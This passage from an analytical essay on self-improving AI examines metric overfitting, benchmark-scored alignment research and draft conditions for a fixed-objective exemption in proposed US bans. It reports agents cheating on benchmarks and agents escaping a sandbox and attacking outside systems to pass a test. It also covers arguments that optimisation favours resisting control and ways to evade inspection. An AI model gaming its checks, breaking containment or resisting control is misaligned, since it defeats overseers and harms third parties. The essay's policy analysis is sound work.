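Even if nobody alters a metric, it becomes less informative as a search keeps using it. Suppose a team has 10,000 validation items and 1,000 candidate models, each of which is right 90% of the time. The candidates make their mistakes independently, and none is better than any other. The standard deviation of each measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{10{,}000}} = 0.003$$

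or 0.3 percentage points. The best of 1,000 such scores lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to be right about 91% of the time. Its advantage of one point is pure luck.

| Equally good candidates | Apparent lead of the winner (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 |

In the table, a thousand times as many candidates adds only half a point, and a validation set four times as large would halve every figure. The problem is worse for a search that looks for small gains. If one of the 1,000 candidates is really half a point better than the rest, it scores highest only about one time in fifteen.

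Small groups of items make the problem much worse. In the factory, balanced accuracy depends heavily on the 100 cracked images. Among 1,000 detectors that would each catch 80% of cracks in the long run, the luckiest will catch about 92 of these 100, raising its balanced accuracy by about six points.

Real candidates are rarely independent, which reduces the effect. Most of them get the same easy items right and the same hard ones wrong. With two independent candidates at 90% accuracy, one would be right and the other wrong on 18% of the items. If any two differ on only 4%, the winner's apparent lead shrinks from one point to about half a point. But a search that builds each candidate on earlier winners can accumulate luck from round to round, which the table does not include.

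*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) demonstrated this accumulation on data with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. An analyst who repeatedly used the held-out data to choose variables got a classifier that seemed to do much better than guessing. The paper proposes a procedure that limits how much each query reveals about the held-out data, so people can reuse the data many more times.

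Studies of real benchmarks have found less damage than this suggests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for two datasets that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models that had done best on the old images still tended to do best on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder, not because of the years of reuse. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked at over a hundred competitions in which entrants saw their scores on one part of the test data and organisers used another part to decide the final result. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

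These findings weaken the case that reusing a metric ruins it, at least for ranking models. But they come from people who submitted models at a human pace. Self-improving agents provide some more recent evidence. Both the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents used 50 Polyglot tasks during the search, and the researchers then tested the best agents on the full set.

| System and tasks | Starting agent | Best agent | Gain (points) |
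|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, 50 tasks from the search | 14.0% | 38.0% | 24.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, full set | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| HyperAgents, 50 tasks from the search | 14.0% | 34.0% | 20.0 |
| HyperAgents, full set | 8.4% | 26.7% | 18.3 |

On the full set, the Darwin Gödel Machine kept about two-thirds of its apparent gain and HyperAgents kept more than nine-tenths, so most of the improvement after 80 rounds of search was real in both cases. The Darwin Gödel Machine's seven-point gap is unsurprising, because a difference that size could easily be due to luck with only 50 tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also note that SWE-bench is probably in language models' training data, which makes the benchmark less useful because the model would start the search with some information about the answers.

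More data reduces errors due to chance but does not correct a biased metric. If the factory's night shift produced most of the cracked parts and photographed them under yellow light, a detector could score well by reacting to the light. Using all 10,000 validation images would not remove this advantage, however often the team tested. Sunehag gives a more extreme example, a program that stores the right answers to the tested inputs and returns a wrong one for some other input. This program passes a fixed test but fails the actual task, and when storing answers takes less work than solving the task, a search that favours less work will select it.

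Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that training never quite produces the model that the objective describes. Suppose the best possible crack detector has a 1% error rate, the best network of the chosen size 2%, the network that best fits the training images 4%, and the one that training actually finds 5%. Each step adds error even though the objective stays the same. The objective also leaves out part of what people want. The system may also alter the data used to score it, as when a recommendation system changes what its users like.

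These gaps may not matter under weak optimisation, but under strong optimisation a higher score can mean a worse result, as it did with the over-optimised reward models. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance when this will start to happen. They expect strong optimisation of capable general-purpose agents to favour behaviour that helps with nearly any objective, such as staying in operation and resisting control, so they want to limit how far developers optimise these agents. Their account directly contradicts premise 3, because the danger arises with an objective that people wrote and never changed.

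Their argument is weakest where it moves from a gap that always exists to one that becomes catastrophic. They call the catastrophic case plausibly the default, which is a judgement about systems nobody has built yet. A more modest version of the argument holds up better. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if benchmarks omit properties such as safety and robustness, self-modification could amplify a fault over successive generations. A fixed metric can't reveal a fault it doesn't measure, and it will miss that fault in every generation.

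### What people keep when the benchmark is fixed

A fixed benchmark does preserve a point of human control, and researchers who build self-improving agents rely on it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the evaluator out of their agents' reach partly for safety and partly to compare runs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest exploring a part of the system that no agent can modify and that can halt the rest. Because the benchmark stays the same, people can also check the archive for which change raised or lowered the score and return to an earlier version.

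Setting the metric lets a person control which changes survive, but this control is less useful when changes come too quickly for the person to understand them. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in two weeks, or about six a day, so a person could read every change. Autoresearch ran about one experiment every four minutes for two days, so a person could hardly have understood each change as it came.

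The best recent argument for benchmark-scored work comes from an Anthropic report by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents, which run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, look for ways to retrain small language models to fix problems such as deceiving users or giving in to manipulative requests. The report calls this work "comparatively safe to automate" because a benchmark settles whether a fix works, while on tasks that are hard to supervise, a person who judges the work badly can miss an automated researcher's mistakes.

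The metric shows that a fixed criterion can be carefully designed. For each of ten failures, people selected three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the software calculates the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method closes, then takes the geometric mean of those shares. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, while one that closes half the gap on all three scores 50%, even though the first has a higher ordinary average. The software also rejects any method that clearly damages the model's general abilities, however high its safety score.

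Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each failure. A separate program scored their work, and the agents never saw the test questions. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. On another benchmark, unknown to the agents, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Agents sometimes cheat on such benchmarks, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs.

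Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and the agents' best methods outperformed them. Because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, the paper's authors treat the comparison mainly as evidence for a division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. The fixed-objective argument assumes a similar division, which looks sensible for this kind of work.

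The supervision argument supports premise 3 only in part. "Comparatively safe" means safer than research that nobody can score reliably, not safer than leaving the work to people. Some of the benchmarks also use language models to grade answers, so the scores can be wrong even when no human is involved. The method is not confined to small models either. In an early study, Claude Sonnet 5 worked as the automated researcher on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, and with about 2,400 training examples the result came close to the released model's scores on the ten failures. The purpose was to make the model safer, but one AI was still improving another of the same family under a fixed metric. A laboratory could substitute a different benchmark, and the same argument would apply equally well to work that made models more capable.

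### A changing objective that does little harm

The opposite arrangement is just as much of a problem for premise 3. Suppose the factory trains a small crack detector with a learned loss that changes after every training step, as in Raymond and colleagues' method, and keeps whichever version has the lowest learned loss on the validation images. The search then produces the criterion that selects the winner, and that criterion changes during the search. Premise 2 is false, so the fixed-objective argument does not exempt this project.

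The worst likely outcome is a poor crack detector. It might flag too many parts or miss faint cracks, and inspectors could discover this by cutting open a sample of parts before the factory relied on it. The detector cannot write code or propose experiments, and improving it would not make the next search more capable. Another department might reuse the learned loss and get a poor detector of scuffed boxes. If a ban exempted only systems with fixed objectives, the factory would need permission for this project, but a laboratory running HyperAgents would not.

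## Writing and checking a fixed-objective exemption

A law's definition of what it forbids would determine whether it stops the factory and allows HyperAgents. Congress has not passed a ban on self-improving AI, but several members have announced or introduced proposals, and at least one proposal would restrict systems that change their own objectives.

### Proposals about a system's own objectives

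On 28 September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in the House of Representatives, announced a bill called the Human Control Over AI Act. He gave a summary to the broadcaster CNBC, and other outlets worked from CNBC's report. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, Khanna wants at least a temporary ban on AI that is "capable of improving itself and modifying its objectives without human input". *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) gives a different version, in which a model would come under the ban either for recursive self-improvement or for altering its core objectives, its containment or its shutdown controls by itself. Stan's outlet, The Next Web, had not seen the bill.

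If a ban covers only systems that both improve themselves and change their own objectives, any system with a fixed benchmark is exempt. HyperAgents would be exempt because it cannot change its evaluator. A laboratory whose agents spent a year designing new models against one benchmark would also be exempt. If either condition is enough to trigger the ban, a fixed benchmark does not exempt a system, and AutoML needs a separate exemption or a definition of self-improvement that excludes it.

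Khanna's own remarks suggest two more versions. *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes him as opposing AI that can "improve itself and exceed human capability". *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* (IANS) describes a television interview in which he said the target was AI that trains itself and that people no longer train. He added that nobody can build this yet.

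| Version of the ban | Factory's grid search | Self-editing agent with a fixed benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Improves itself and modifies its objectives without human input | Outside | Outside |
| Recursively self-improves, or changes its core objectives, containment or shutdown controls | Outside, unless courts read "self-improve" loosely | Inside |
| Improves itself and exceeds human capability | Outside | Outside until it exceeds human capability |
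| Trains itself, with no people training it | Arguable, since a script runs the training | Outside if it cannot retrain its language model |

Stan's version is probably closest to the bill, because a list that includes containment and shutdown controls reads like legislative drafting. The "and" in the other report may loosely join two separate things Khanna wants to ban. Still, a court would have to apply whichever conjunction ended up in the statute, and the bill would carry criminal penalties for knowingly deploying an unauthorised system.

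The phrase "without human input" has a similar weakness. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain imagines a chain of AIs that each build the next, and suggests that people might ask each one to refine the definition of "better". The company could then truthfully say that every later change of objective had human input, because each followed from one instruction that people gave at the start. Under the "and" version this chain would be legal, although its AIs would have the power described as dangerous in premise 3.

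Loose readings of "self-improve" are possible because experts also use the term loosely. Peter Bentley, a professor at University College London, points out in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that self-improving computer systems, such as evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning, are decades old. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some companies count any feedback from AI on model improvement as recursive self-improvement, while others count only fully autonomous work. The broader definition covers most of AutoML.

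In June 2026, Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, proposed a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion without legal force. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026) calls for the government to work with AI companies on research to control the ability of AI systems to develop self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation or self-replication, or to otherwise establish "their own goals and objectives". A companion amendment by Sherman would widen a definition in the same bill to include AI that could cause widespread loss of human control or that shows indicators of self-awareness. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, his office's page on a related bill, describes his concern that AI might become a "creature" with objectives of its own.

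Sherman means the goals that a finished system pursues when it acts, and Khanna's "core objectives" may well mean the same. None of the five things called "objective" in the factory's search is a goal in this sense, and a fixed metric does not determine such goals. Suppose a laboratory keeps whichever agent solves the most benchmark tasks. One agent might solve them because it follows instructions, and another because it seeks high scores by any means available, yet both could score the same. To apply an exemption for "systems that cannot change their objectives", an inspector would therefore have to look for goals inside a neural network. If the exemption referred to the selection metric instead, the inspector could check something that people can read.

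All this wording may still change. Pending bills lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then have majorities in both chambers. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still expects passing legislation to be difficult, partly because President Trump objects to anything that could hinder the industry.

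### Criteria that look elsewhere

Under most other proposals, it doesn't matter who controls the objective. The 2024 red line that *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* attributes to international scientists requires explicit human approval and assistance whenever AI improves AI, so a system crosses the line if either is missing. An engineer who starts a grid search in the evening has approved it, but nobody assists it until morning. If a grid search counts as AI, the overnight run breaks the rule, read strictly, whatever metric it optimizes.

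OpenAI also looks at human involvement, but would restrict much less. It opposes fully autonomous self-improvement until safe conditions for it exist, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek report on its proposal for international standards. The standards would include shared measures of progress towards self-improvement and oversight rules that trigger an immediate review, but would not require licensing. A rule against full autonomy would not affect AutoML, and at present it would affect few other systems. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, reports that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

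Other proposals set thresholds for computing power. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. The House bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. A draft international agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 sets a lower cap of 10²⁴ operations.

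The factory falls below both thresholds. If training one crack detector takes 10¹⁷ operations, a search over 1,000 of them takes 10²⁰, which is a hundred-thousandth of the House bill's threshold. A compute threshold thus protects small-scale AutoML without anyone having to examine its metrics. The same bill would stop a laboratory from running a grid search over three learning rates to fine-tune its largest model, however carefully people had fixed the metric. A fixed-objective exemption would allow that search, and so would let the laboratory keep improving the models that the pause is meant to freeze. The bill's effect on self-editing agents is less clear. An agent like HyperAgents changes the code around a language model but not the model's weights, so much would depend on whether the bill treats new surrounding code as a modification of the model.

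The Sanders–Casar bill would also ban superintelligence, which it defines partly by the ability to destroy or disempower humanity. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Sanders's office adds that the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. A system can have such a capability whether or not people chose the score used to select it.

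A last group of proposals would start by measuring self-improvement. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would give NIST, the federal standards agency, the job of tracking it, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. IFP's call to specify the riskiest kinds of automated research also belongs in this group. The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit that has started a programme on the subject, says there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson, its director for AI security research, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The fixed-objective argument is one possible answer to the first question, but a law could use it only by stating the test precisely.

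### Four draft conditions

The four questions about a criterion, on authorship, timing, access and grounding, translate into conditions that an operator would have to meet:

1. Before the search starts, the operator records the metric, the data behind it and the rule for keeping candidates and stopping.
2. Neither the searcher nor any candidate can change these items or the software that applies them.
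3. The operator can trace every verdict to human labels, physical measurements or rules that no system in the search produced.
4. A named person approves any change to the recorded items before it takes effect, and the operator rescores the current best candidate under both versions.

The first condition has to cover the data because correcting labels can change which candidate wins even if the formula stays the same. It also has to cover the rule for keeping candidates, or a team could record balanced accuracy and then choose by something else. A phrase such as "a good crack detector" would not qualify, because two inspectors could apply it differently.

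The second condition uses the word "can" so that an instruction to leave the scoring file alone does not meet it. The condition covers candidates as well as the searcher because a candidate may be a program, and one that runs on the same machine as the scorer could edit the scores. A stricter draft would also cover the operator's other searches, since one search may supply the judge that another uses.

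Tracing a verdict back to people is easy for the 10,000 labelled images but hard for a model judge. A reward model learns from human comparisons, so its owner could claim that every score comes from people. But the factory's judge agreed with people on nearly every image and still picked the wrong detector. For model judges, the third condition must therefore also require that people regularly grade a sample of the outputs the search selects.

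The fourth condition does not require the objective to stay strictly fixed. A factory that switches to a new alloy should be able to change its metric without losing the exemption, and a manager who picks among several trade-offs afterwards could sign for her choice. Naming a person has a precedent in finance, where regulators have long required firms to name supervisors for the automated systems they deploy, according to National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*.

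Sign-off doesn't have to take much time. The main Red Queen runs had only 14 checkpoints at which the evaluator could change, so one person could review every replacement. Raymond and colleagues update their loss at every training step, which is too often for anyone to approve each version, but the fourth condition doesn't require approval as long as the loss isn't used to choose the winner.

### Six cases

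| Case | Recorded beforehand | No write access | Verdicts traceable to outside data | Human sign-off on changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search on labelled images | Yes | Yes | Yes, human labels | No changes | Qualifies |
| Learned loss, with a validation metric choosing the winner | Yes, for the metric | Yes | Yes, human labels | No changes to the metric | Qualifies |
| Meta-learned rule in a new environment | Yes, if people write a reward there | Yes | Only if people measure return there | No changes | Depends on measurement |
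| Frozen model judge | Yes | Yes | Only if people grade a sample of what it selects | No changes | Doubtful |
| Co-evolved evaluator | Anchor and replacement rule only | No, the search writes the evaluators | Partly | No, replacement is automatic | Does not qualify |
| Self-editing agent with a fixed benchmark | Yes | Yes, if the benchmark is out of reach | Yes, tests | No changes | Qualifies |

The second row is correct only if the team makes its selections using the metric alone. If the team also uses the learned loss to decide when to stop training, part of the criterion comes from the search itself, and the project fails the second condition.

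A small change could bring the co-evolved evaluator much closer to meeting the conditions. If a person approved each replacement, the search would only propose evaluators, and the second and fourth conditions would be met, at least formally. The third would still be a problem in the paper-writing experiment, where only model reviewers scored the writers.

Of the difficult cases, the self-editing agent qualifies most clearly, although agents like it are much closer than a crack detector to what the bans target. Work with a clear metric can also move quickly. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, quotes a study by the evaluation organisation METR, which found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Sceptics replied that the public report left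 out much of the data and that Anthropic's spending on computing had grown even faster, so AI assistance may explain only part of the gain.

A drafter could add a fifth condition, that no system the search produces takes part in a later search, either as the searcher or as one of its tools. A search for a crack detector meets this condition. HyperAgents fails it in the second round, when an agent from the first round starts editing. But the condition covers only direct loops. Karpathy's agent tuned a small model that would never run the agent, and a laboratory could copy the resulting improvements by hand into the large model that does. Extending the condition to findings as well as systems would make it too broad, because engineers commonly use network layouts found by automated search.

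The fifth condition would matter less in a bill with a compute threshold, which would already exclude the factory, than in one like Khanna's, if his ban has no threshold. Stan describes Khanna's proposed agency as focusing on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, but this does not settle whether the ban would apply to everyone else.

### What an inspector would need to see

An inspector first needs proof that the record came before the search. The operator could compute a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character of the scoring code or data, and give it to the agency on the first day. The operator would keep the files, so a factory would not have to hand over its photographs. If the files produce the same hash on the last day, they have not changed.

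Matching files do not prove that the search used them. To check that, the inspector has to rerun the scorer on the candidates and compare the results with the logged scores, so the operator has to keep both the candidates and the log. Suppose a search produced 1,000 candidates and a different scorer had graded 50 of them. An inspector who rescored 60 at random would include at least one of those 50 about 96% of the time, and would find a mismatch if the two scorers disagreed about it. The sample should always include the winner, because one false score is enough to change the result.

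An inspector needs to test the access restrictions as well as read the permission settings, by logging in with the searcher's credentials and trying to alter the scoring file. This is simple for a script at the factory. In a large laboratory, AI research agents have insider-level access to the most sensitive code, data and models, according to Sarma and colleagues, so the inspector would have to check every route from the agent to the scorer. The National Law Review article describes a July 2026 incident in which AI agents in a developer's test environment escaped their sandbox and attacked outside systems to pass a test they expected to fail. The developer did not notice until one of the targets traced the attack. Permission settings that looked correct on paper would not have protected a scorer from those agents.

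To check the third condition, an inspector would pick some verdicts and trace each to its source, such as the person who labelled a photograph or the sensor that weighed a part. If a model supplied the labels, the inspector has to trace further back, to whatever people used to check the model. To check the fourth, the inspector needs a list of changes with names, dates and reasons, and the best candidate's old and new scores at each change.

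Little of this information reaches any government today. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting from leading laboratories on how much of their research is automated, how much computing AI-directed experiments use, or how much AI-generated ideas contribute to model improvements. The accord that technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 provides for internal and external auditors, but it is voluntary. Khanna's bill, as Stan describes it, would put independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory and make it a crime for employees to disable logging. Embedded auditors are far more than a factory with one search script needs. For that factory, a self-certified record, kept for a few years and open to inspection on request, would probably be enough.

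Even a perfect inspection would establish only that one criterion applied throughout. Live Science's article on self-improvement research raises the separate difficulty of telling whether a system has become more capable or has learned to exploit weaknesses in how people measure it. The inspector could ask for a test on data that played no part in the search. The result would provide some evidence about the gains, but it wouldn't show whether the operator had kept to the four conditions.

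### Meeting the words alone

An operator could get the exemption while evading the constraint in several ways. For example, one line in the recorded scoring file could send each candidate to an outside model and return that model's score. The file's hash would stay the same even if the provider replaced the model every week. The record must therefore include everything the scorer calls, along with the weights or a frozen copy of any model.

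A subtler method is to record a metric that does little of the selecting. Suppose the factory records "balanced accuracy of at least 90%" as its metric, 400 of 1,000 candidates reach it, and a model judge then chooses among the 400. Going from 1,000 candidates to 400 takes about 1.3 halvings, and going from 400 to one takes another 8.6, so the human-set metric did 13% of the selecting. An inspector can calculate this share by counting how many candidates the recorded metric alone would have left, and a law could require that the winner be the top scorer on that metric. This would sometimes get in the way, for example when a team wants the smallest of several equally accurate models, but the team could record size as the tie-breaker in advance.

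Operators could also split a project into linked searches that each qualify for the exemption on their own, so inspectors have to examine the whole project, including any search whose output ends up in a scorer.

Human sign-off is the easiest condition to meet in name only. A manager could approve 14 new evaluators in a minute, or could read each one carefully and still have no idea whether it was better. InfoCom reports OpenAI's concern that people will lose practical control if they cannot oversee research they no longer understand, and the Hyperdimensional essay calls for human control "not just in name but in actual fact". Rescoring the best candidate gives the manager some concrete evidence, and a few examples on which the old and new evaluators disagree would give her more. If she has to record which evaluator she thinks is right, an inspector can at least see whether she looked at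 the examples.
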